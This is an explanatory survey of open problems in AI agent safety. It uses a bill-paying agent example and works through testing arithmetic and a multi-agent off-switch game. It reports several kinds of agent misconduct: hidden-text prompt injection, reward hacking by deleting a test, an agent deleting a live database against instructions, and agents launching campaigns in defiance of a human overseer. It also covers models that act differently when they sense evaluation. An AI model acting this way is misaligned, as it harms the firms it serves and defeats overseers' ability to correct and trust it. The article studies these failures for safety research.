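# Unsolved problems in AI agent safety and why the answers are still incomplete

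## AI agents and the kinds of safety they need

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop where it plans, uses tools, sees the results and acts again, with little human direction. Companies sell agents that write software, search the web, book travel and handle office paperwork, and hobbyists run open-source ones on their own machines. Research on agent safety is young and borrows from computer security, aircraft and reactor engineering, and older work on getting AI models to do what people intend. Researchers do not yet agree on how to divide up the subject.

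Definitions of an agent differ mostly in emphasis. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus software that gives the model tools. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent more briefly as a language model that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, emphasizes that an agent works out for itself how to reach the goal, while older automation follows a fixed script.

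### How the loop runs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or move money. Those actions are carried out by ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the layer through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects things outside itself.

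Suppose a firm sets up an agent to handle its bills. The agent reads each invoice, checks the firm's emails to confirm that somebody ordered the goods, and pays it. On Monday an employee types "pay this week's invoices". The harness sends the model a block of text containing that request, the firm's standing instructions and a list of tools (open a file, search the mailbox, make a payment). The model produces a line in a fixed format that amounts to "open the invoice folder". The harness parses the line, checks that the agent has permission, opens the folder and adds the contents to the block of text. The model uses the longer text to produce its next line, perhaps a search of the mailbox for the supplier's name. A few turns later, the model proposes a payment of €4,200 to a paper merchant. The harness compares the amount with the firm's limit, sends the order to the bank and records the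 result, and the loop moves on to the next invoice. The loop ends when the model proposes no further action, or when it reaches a limit or a question only the employee can settle.

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, writes the same cycle in symbols. An agent has a model π, a memory M, a set of tools T, a set of checks V and an environment E. At step t it collects an observation o_t from the environment and retrieves whatever in memory bears on it, m_t. The model then draws a proposed action from a probability distribution:

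a_t ~ π( · | o_t, m_t)

The checks V screen the proposal, a tool in T carries it out, and both E and M change before step t+1. Because the action is sampled, the same invoice and emails can lead to different actions on different days. From the second step onwards, the agent works in an environment it has altered.

An agent's short-term memory is the growing block of text, and its long-term memory is the files or databases that last from one session to the next. The block has a maximum length, so when it fills up, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that, even without an attacker, the summary can drop an instruction like "confirm before acting", and the agent then carries on without it.

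Permissions determine which actions the harness carries out. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each action to always run, wait for approval or never run, so an agent may read a calendar freely but have to ask before sending an invitation. The environment is everything the agent can reach, including files, websites and accounts. The same agent can do more damage on a laptop inside a company network than on a private phone. Anthropic notes that a well-trained model can still fail because of a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool. Testing the model alone therefore leaves much of the agent untested.

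### Why acting differs from answering

*Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) contrasts a chatbot that suggests flights with an agent that picks the cheapest one, buys the ticket, fills in the passport details and emails the boarding pass. A traveller can ignore a bad suggestion from the chatbot, but loses money if the agent makes a bad booking.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. A filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, as Li and colleagues observe, but it can't recall an email that has been sent or a transfer that has cleared. Xu separates read-only queries, which need little checking, from payments and changes to live systems, which need more evidence or a person's confirmation. Agents have already made mistakes with both payments and live systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit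 coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Joshi describes a user who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest eggs nearby, but the agent bought a dozen at a total cost of $31. An agent's actions can also affect people who never chose to use one, as in the 2026 incidents described by Australia's science agency CSIRO, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real outside systems.

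Errors also accumulate across steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a twenty-step task correctly about 82% of the time (0.99^20). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 36% of the time. Real steps are not independent. An agent may notice an earlier mistake and repair it, but a wrong early conclusion also stays in the text the model works from, and later steps build on it.

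Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. An employee's request and a supplier's email both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts it should treat as instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone hides instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose a firm's data without anyone clicking on anything.

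Weaker supervision underlies all of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent fails, because it acts by itself. The difference between agents and chatbots is still one of degree. A chatbot that searches the web also reads text written by strangers, and Qi and colleagues note that few of these risks are unique to agents. However, a single lapse can have greater consequences when the system is an agent.

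### Seven dimensions of safety

A dimension of safety is one respect in which an agent can be safe or unsafe. The seven below cover most research on agent safety.

| Dimension | What it concerns | A failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Whether the agent does its task correctly, time after time and under small changes in conditions | A travel agent books the right date on Monday and, given the same request on Tuesday, the wrong one. |
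| Alignment | The degree to which the agent pursues what the people it works for intend, within the limits they would set | A coding agent, told to make a failing test pass, deletes the test. |
| Security | Whether outsiders can take control of the agent or corrupt what it works from | An inbox assistant reads a stranger's email and, on the email's hidden instructions, forwards private messages to the stranger. |
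| Resistance to misuse | Whether the agent refuses to help its own user do harm | An agent writes and sends a thousand fraudulent emails because its user asked it to. |
| Privacy | Whether information stays with the people and purposes it was meant for | A scheduling agent explains a cancelled meeting to a client by naming the user's medical appointment. |
| Group behaviour | What happens when agents act on one another | One agent invents a figure, four others pass it along, and it ends up in a report as fact. |
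| Oversight with accountability | Whether people can follow, stop and undo what the agent does, and establish who answers for it | An agent changes a customer's contract overnight, and no record shows who authorised it. |

The deleted test is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure of success without doing what the task was for. Security and resistance to misuse both involve an adversary, who is an outsider in the case of security and the user in the case of misuse.

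Other papers divide the field differently. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, uses three categories: systems that misbehave unprompted, attackers who steer them with crafted input, and people who use them to do harm. Li and colleagues have ten risk categories, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, pairs ten hazards with ten principles for containing them. Some schemes classify risks along several dimensions instead of in a single list. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes every unsafe run by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm that resulted. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) sorts threats by the part of the system they affect, the boundary at which they arise, the security property they violate and the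 architecture in which researchers tested them.

Publications also define the same terms differently. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they use "safety" to mean only that failures stay within a bounded severity. They exclude deliberate attacks and value alignment. NIST counts an uncompromised model that pursues the wrong objective as a security risk, while in the table above it would fall under alignment. Two publications that report on "agent security" may therefore have measured different things.

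The seven categories are a working choice. They sort failures by what went wrong. Memory and tools have no rows of their own because either can contribute to any of the seven. An engineer deciding where in a harness to put a check would do better with categories based on the system's components.

### The invoice agent, dimension by dimension

The firm's bill-paying agent can fail in each of these ways. Its reliability failures might include misreading a smudged scan and paying €42,000 instead of €4,200, or paying the same invoice twice when somebody reruns the batch.

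Now suppose the firm rates the agent by how many invoices it closes each week. One invoice has no matching order in the mailbox, but the agent finds a vague email about "supplies", counts it as a match and pays. This is a failure of alignment, because the agent read everything correctly but pursued a higher count and ignored the firm's reason for counting.

A fraudster tries another way in and sends an invoice with a line of white text on the white page, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the new account needs no confirmation. The employee sees an ordinary bill. The agent reads the extra line and obeys it, and the firm has a security failure. An employee could also steal without any hidden text, by asking the agent to draw up bills from a company that does not exist, write emails to support them and pay them. An agent that complies has failed to resist misuse. (Whether it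 is also misaligned depends on whether it works for the employee or for the firm. The phrase "the people it works for" leaves that open.)

An agent can breach privacy without anyone intending harm. To check a bill from a clinic, the firm's agent searches the mailbox, finds a colleague's sick note and quotes it in a query to the clinic's billing contractor. Agents can also fail as a group. Suppose the paper merchant uses an agent too. The merchant's agent answers each query with a revised invoice, the firm's agent treats each revision as a new bill, and by morning the firm has paid for the same paper eleven times, although each agent followed its owner's instructions. Oversight and accountability fail as well. The finance director doesn't find out until Friday, and the log records that "the agent" paid, but not which email it relied on or who had raised the payment limit. The firm, the software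 vendor and the bank each hold another responsible.

The firm's fixes for these problems can interact, meaning that changing an agent on one dimension of safety changes it on another. After the fraud, the director might require approval for every payment, but by the third week the employee might be approving sixty at a time without opening them. Anthropic reports that users do sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Or the firm might let the agent remember each supplier's correspondence and bank details so that it can spot a changed account. This helps against fraud but creates a store of personal information that can leak. Qi and colleagues make the general point that more memory can make an agent more effective while raising the risk to privacy. The firm could also make its agent treat every emailed instruction as suspect, but the agent might then ignore a supplier who really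 has changed banks.

### Known unknowns and the three claims

A firm that uses an AI agent to pay invoices has no good way to predict how often the agent would pay a forged one in a year of ordinary use. This is a known unknown, a question that researchers can state but cannot yet answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "unknown unknowns" for dangers nobody has thought of. A list of open problems can contain only known unknowns, so even a complete list would understate what is missing.

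A widely held view of agent safety combines three claims, and a person could accept one without the next.

The first claim is that an agent's safety has several dimensions. This claim would be false if a single measure were enough, for instance if the agents that made the fewest mistakes were always also the hardest to defraud and the best at keeping information private.

The second claim is that the dimensions interact. This does not follow from the first, because separate dimensions could be independent, just as a mechanic can fix a car's brakes without touching its headlights. Experiments are needed to find out whether the dimensions interact in agents, since the invoice example only shows how they could.

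The third claim is that the answers are incomplete because the technology is young. The first part, that the answers are incomplete, has broad support. The International AI Safety Report finds that no combination of methods yet gives the high reliability that critical uses require. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's request widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that established cybersecurity practice is still relevant but needs adapting. In April 2025, Joshi asked what keeps agents from harming people and answered that "no one really knows".

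The cause of these gaps is harder to establish. AI agent safety may be a young field and still lack answers for some other reason. If youth is the explanation, the gaps should narrow as researchers gain experience. There is less reason to expect that if some gaps are impossible to close, if adequate methods exist but go unused, or if most of the gaps come from one unsolved root problem.

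## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

The idea that one kind of safety can affect another is older than AI agents. Researchers who studied lost spacecraft and damaged reactors found that a system can fail while all of its parts work. The underlying question is whether a system made of safe parts is itself safe. For AI agents, the parts might be a model and its tools, several agents that share work, or several safeguards against the same fraud.

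### A spacecraft lost with no broken part

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander. As its landing legs unfolded during descent, they produced a spurious signal, which was normal for that equipment. The software's specification treated such a signal as touchdown, so the program shut off the descent engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers hadn't considered how the two would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

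She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably meet its quota while leaking poison. Improving reliability can sometimes make accidents worse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

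Safety rules can also conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, and they must open anywhere in an emergency. An engineer who checks each rule separately could approve both without noticing that the doors can't satisfy both in an emergency between stations.

A review of Leveson's book, *System safety engineering* (2014), quotes her conclusion that safety is "a system property, not a component property". In *Safety-III*, a later paper about hospitals, Leveson explains that engineers can safely study parts one at a time only if taking the system apart does not distort the property they care about, and if the interactions among the parts are fairly simple and all known.

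This argument shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but not which dimensions of an agent's safety affect which others. Each of the seven dimensions could affect any of the other six, so researchers have 42 possible effects of one dimension on another to look for. There are also 35 groups of three dimensions.

### Complexity, coupling and the objection from safe airliners

The sociologist Charles Perrow tried to identify the systems most prone to such accidents. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four failures combined there, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Their instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

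*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties behind Perrow's theory. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions that people can't see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects many others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another dean can stand in for an absent one, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen. He called such accidents normal because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

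In an AI agent, an early step can easily affect a much later one, and the result can take effect before anyone can intervene. For example, a sentence from a supplier's invoice stays in the text the model works from and can influence a payment forty steps later. If the harness sends payments immediately, nobody has time to notice the problem.

The standard objection is that some complex systems run very safely. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex, tightly coupled systems. Yet Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that airliners rarely crash and that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over sixty years. They add that mining, which ranks fairly low on Perrow's chart, has a long record of deadly accidents. The airline trade association IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million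 flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million.

Perrow allowed that normal accidents may be rare, so a low accident rate doesn't refute his theory, but this also makes the theory hard to test. Another problem is that he may have judged some systems to be loosely coupled because they had few accidents, as he admitted in a remark that Leveson and colleagues quote.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations with long safety records, such as air traffic control, and credited their training, their attention to small problems and the priority they gave to safety. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control was never tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors with controlled handovers, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. This reply isn't circular, because anyone can check these design features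 without looking at the accident record. It also supports Perrow's view that coupling matters, but his pessimism is harder to defend, because engineers can often choose looser coupling if they accept some loss of efficiency. The firm with the invoice agent could hold every payment for a day, though it would then pay some suppliers late.

### Two agents and one leak

Agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a firm wants to keep private records from reaching outsiders. It runs a records agent, which can open staff files but can't send anything outside the firm, and a letters agent, which can email anyone but can't open staff files. Each agent passes every test when tested alone, because a leak requires both abilities.

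Then somebody gives the agents a shared notes folder. A supplier emails to ask why nobody has answered its query. The letters agent copies the question into the folder, the records agent writes that the employee in charge is recovering from surgery, and the letters agent emails this to the supplier. Both agents stayed within their permissions, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the leak.

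Some properties still hold when agents are combined. If neither agent has any means of deleting a file, the pair can't delete one either. Rules about totals or where information can go fail more easily. Two agents with a spending limit of €5,000 each can spend €10,000 between them. The firm could have the harness label everything that comes from a staff file and block labelled content from outgoing mail, but this only works if the label stays attached when an agent rephrases the information.

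*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) uses a worked model to make the same point about permission checks: limited tests of individual agents don't establish a guarantee for the system. The model has no action for shutting an agent down, so it doesn't show whether agents that each accept shutdown would also accept it as a group.

### Agents that accept correction alone and refuse it together

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that uncertainty can give an agent a reason to be corrigible. Suppose the invoice agent estimates that a payment has a 60% chance of gaining the firm €1,000 and a 40% chance of losing it the same amount. Paying at once is worth €200 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the agent first asks an employee who always knows the right answer, the employee blocks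 the bad payments and the average rises to €600. An agent that aims for the best result for the firm will therefore ask.

Real employees make mistakes, which makes asking less valuable. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, write μ for the value an agent expects from acting, σ for its uncertainty about that value and β for how erratic the overseer is. If the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve, it prefers to wait for approval when

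|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

The agent is more willing to wait when its uncertainty is greater and less willing when its overseer is more erratic. It acts without asking if μ is far enough above zero, and switches itself off if μ is far enough below zero.

Dable-Heath and colleagues had already extended the game to several agents in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) and found particular cases in which suitable beliefs make the agents corrigible. Agrawal and colleagues asked whether agents that are corrigible on their own stay corrigible in a group. In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a single marketing manager can stop either campaign. Each agent can launch its campaign in defiance of the manager, wait for the manager's decision, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4u₁ +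 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would be worth alone.

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. The threshold is then 0.5, so either agent would wait if alone. The table shows what the agents expect from each combination of choices, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
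| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from waiting but 0.41 from launching, so it launches. Agent 2 now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Both launching is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite actions where neither agent can do better by changing its choice alone. Yet both agents expect less from it than they would if both waited. They launch because an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money, and the manager makes enough mistakes for this to matter.

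Once agent 2 launches, agent 1 needs to consider only the difference its own campaign makes, which is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The expected value of this difference is 0.384. If agent 1's estimates of the two campaigns are independent, the variance (σ² in the formula) is 0.32, so the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1 was waiting because it was uncertain, and sharing the budget has reduced that uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

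If the values of the two campaigns simply add up, agent 1's campaign contributes u₁ whatever agent 2 does. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case, individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together, in groups of any size. The result can fail if the combined value differs even slightly from the sum. For example, if an agent expects 0.4 from its own campaign and running both adds a bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5.

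The negative theorem proves only that such failures exist, although Agrawal and colleagues report finding them under many other ways of combining values. It assumes two agents that choose simultaneously, can't communicate, know each other's beliefs and don't revise their own. It also assumes one overseer who knows the true values but chooses erratically. Letting the agents communicate could make the problem better or worse. A language model has no explicit μ or σ to put into the formula, so the theorem gives engineers a reason to test agents in groups but no estimate of how often groups will fail.

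An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example in which two rival countries use agents to respond to a cyber crisis. Agrawal and colleagues give each agent a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts without approval, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting is stable, but so is both acting, because an agent that expects its rival to act gets 3 by acting too and 2 by waiting.

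### The arithmetic of steps and safeguards

Composition also matters within a single agent, because errors accumulate from step to step. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes about 82% of twenty-step tasks but 60.5% of fifty-step tasks (0.99^50). To complete 99% of fifty-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.98% of steps right, or make one error in 5,000 steps. An agent that still erred on 1% of steps but caught and fixed half of those errors would complete about 78% of fifty-step tasks.

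Combining safeguards can help the firm, because a forged invoice has to get past all of them. Suppose the firm scans incoming mail, uses an agent trained to ignore suspicious instructions and has a second model review each payment. Each safeguard misses 10% of forgeries. If the misses are independent, 0.1% of forgeries get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of forged invoices, and a tenth of each safeguard's misses have the same cause. All three might rely on copies of one model that misclassifies a certain style of forgery as genuine. This shared weakness alone lets 1% of forgeries past all three safeguards. The other misses, about 9% for each safeguard, coincide by chance on about 0.07% of forgeries. The total is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the 0.1% that would get past independent safeguards. Adding a fourth or fifth safeguard with the same weakness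 could never bring the total below 1%. A fraudster who discovered the weakness would get far more than 1% of forgeries through by sending only that style.

When one cause disables both a part and its backup, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The Challenger space shuttle had backup O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, but the primary ring's failure led to the backup's failure. Leveson and colleagues write that the backup had also made managers overconfident about launching in cold weather. A safeguard can even cause the accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

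The firm can look for shared weaknesses by counting the forgeries that get past all three safeguards, since the separate miss rates don't reveal them. It can also make the safeguards less alike. Anderson (2026), of the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that something in a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once. The paper recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so using a different model may reduce shared weaknesses without removing them.

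### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can correctly determine from code alone, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever misbehave, so a firm cannot use such a program to avoid all this testing. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, and it shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

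No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever pay a forged invoice. If such a checker existed, it could also be used to find out whether any given program P ever finishes. It would only need to check a new program that runs P with its access to payments switched off and then, if P finishes, pays a forged invoice. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it finishes.

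The theorem concerns a procedure that works for every possible program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" can still be correct whenever it gives a definite answer, and engineers can refuse to run anything it can't approve. They can also build systems that are easy to check. A harness rule that blocks payments above €5,000 without approval may take only a few lines of code, and a programmer can prove that those lines work whatever the model proposes. (Strictly, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check one by one.)

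Some researchers want to extend this approach to the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a small set of utility functions (numerical measures of what an agent is to pursue) that guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the players see only part of the situation. The proof applies only to an agent that has those utility functions, and it doesn't show whether training has produced them in a particular model.

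### Limits that would remain

Better engineering could ease most of these difficulties by reducing the mistakes agents make at each step, the weaknesses safeguards share, and the degree to which agents depend on one another. However, a universal checker will remain impossible, as will a general rule that safe parts make a safe whole. A firm that connects two agents will need evidence about the pair, either from testing the two together or from a proof that covers the connection.

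A proof also needs a precise statement of what must not happen. The harness can check "never pay more than €5,000 without approval", but "never pay a forged invoice" depends on facts about the supplier that may not be in the agent's files. If a forged letter is identical to a genuine one and the agent has no other information, even a perfect reader can't tell them apart. The firm can phone the supplier, which takes time. Otherwise it has to decide how many genuine suppliers it is willing to pay late to stop one forgery.

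## How much testing would show that an agent is safe

A firm that can't prove its agent will never pay a forged invoice can still test it. If the agent rejects all 1,000 different forgeries in a test, that is encouraging, but an agent that pays one forgery in 500 would still pass about one time in seven. The firm needs to know how high the failure rate could be even when the agent passes.

### The rule of three

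Let p be the chance that the agent fails on any one run, and suppose the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

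By the statisticians' rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests of that length would turn up at least one failure. The firm's 1,000 clean runs therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 1,000 at that confidence level. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 clean runs.

One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. The runs also have to differ, because trying the same forgery 30,000 times tests only that forgery. Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they overlook half of them, the firm needs 60,000 runs that look clean. Failures are easy to overlook in a large set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by its models missed one because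 it left out some of the relevant transcripts.

The table shows how the numbers grow. It counts one action, such as checking and paying an invoice, as one run. It assumes that each run takes five minutes and that the tester has 100 copies of the agent.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Testing time | Failures a day at this rate, in 100 million actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 minutes | 1,000,000 |
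| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 104 days | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 28 years | 1 |

A failure rate that is acceptable to a customer may be far too high for the agent's vendor. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a firm that pays 2,000 invoices a year would expect one bad payment every five years, while a vendor whose agents take 100 million actions a day would expect 10,000 failures daily. Even at one failure per million actions, the vendor would expect 100 a day, and a test of 30,000 runs would have a 97% chance of showing no failures at all.

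### Testing several conditions at once

An average failure rate can hide conditions in which the agent does much worse. Suppose the tester picks one condition for each of the seven dimensions of safety and tests it at three levels. For example, the scan might be clear, smudged or barely legible, and the hidden text absent, crude or skilful. That makes 3^7 = 2,187 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in every combination would take about 66 million runs without a failure, or more than six years with the same 100 copies.

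Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. If the agent's failure rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 in every combination, about 109 of the 2,187 would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident in all of them together, the tester would need about 107,000 runs for each one, or 234 million in total.

Testers can avoid most of this work if they accept a weaker conclusion. A firm that cares only about the overall failure rate can test 30,000 cases drawn at random from ordinary use, however many conditions there are. But if all the combinations are equally common, each gets only about 14 runs. An agent that fails a fifth of the time in one combination could still meet the firm's limit, because that flaw would add only 0.9 failures per 10,000 runs to the overall rate.

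Another option is to test pairs of conditions, using 18 combinations in which every level of each condition appears with every level of every other. This reduces the 66 million runs to 540,000 but can miss a failure that needs three particular conditions at once. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also recommend accelerated tests, which concentrate on situations where trouble is likely, such as corrupted memory or a faulty tool. These tests find faults sooner, but the firm has to know how often those situations occur to turn the results into a failure rate for ordinary use.

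Knowledge from outside the test can also reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose an engineer believes that the agent either never pays forgeries or pays 1 in 10,000. If she thinks these equally likely, she needs about 29,000 clean runs to bring the chance that the agent is faulty down to 5%. If inspecting the design has already made her 90% sure that the agent is sound, she needs only about 7,500. But the shorter test is much less likely to expose a mistake in the inspection.

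### Precedents from aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

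Repairing faults during the test doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had dropped as testers removed bugs, and extended the trend to the one-in-a-billion target. To reach it, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to find.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair improve reliability more slowly over time. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so fixing later ones improves reliability less. In one command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only a long run without failures can give much confidence that it hasn't.

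Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers have about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet's fatality rate is no higher, its makers would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so a few million miles could be enough to test for those.

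Derek Jones, a software engineer, called the 400-year figure silly because 100,000 cars driven for an hour on most days would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked what a maker could show before putting cars on the road in large numbers. A fleet of 100,000 cars in daily use would already have exposed the public to the risk.

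Testing can still be useful for more modest targets. A vendor can copy an agent more cheaply than a car, and can easily carry out the 30,000 runs for the invoice agent. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Strigini (2025) points out in *A brief update on inevitable doubt* that scheduled air travel also became remarkably safe, although tests before certification couldn't have demonstrated the rates that designers were aiming for. Confidence in a new airliner comes partly from design rules, inspections and experience with earlier types. In the mailing-list exchange with Jones, Strigini stresses that safe operation adds to the confidence people already had, and that the result depends heavily on that initial confidence. The arithmetic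 will stay the same as agent technology matures, but engineers don't yet have much experience to justify high initial confidence in an agent.

### Updates, unfamiliar conditions and attackers

The rule of three assumes that the agent and its work stay the same, but agents change quickly. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates models before release, published its findings on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, on Mythos 5.1 in September after ten business days of access, and on Mythos 5.2 in November. METR was mainly assessing whether the models could automate AI research, but anyone testing their safety would have had to keep up with the same three versions in five months.

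An update can improve one kind of safety and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn tests, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired when the model, its reference material or its tools change. That may be too strict, because after a small change the old results could still justify some starting confidence, but nobody has a reliable rule for how much.

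Even an unchanged agent may meet conditions that its testers left out. A firm might test its agent on tidy English invoices, then buy a company in Poland and give the agent invoices in Polish. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

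Attackers cause a different problem, because they don't send invoices at random. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets a forgery past the agent. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a fraudster who can try 3,000 wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works. Once the fraudster uses only that wording, the firm can't estimate its losses from the failure rate in its random test.

### Models that notice the test

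Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. A model that behaves better when it recognizes this will look safer than it is.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic used a narrower measure. It examined the model's internal workings during audits and counted the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice. This share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

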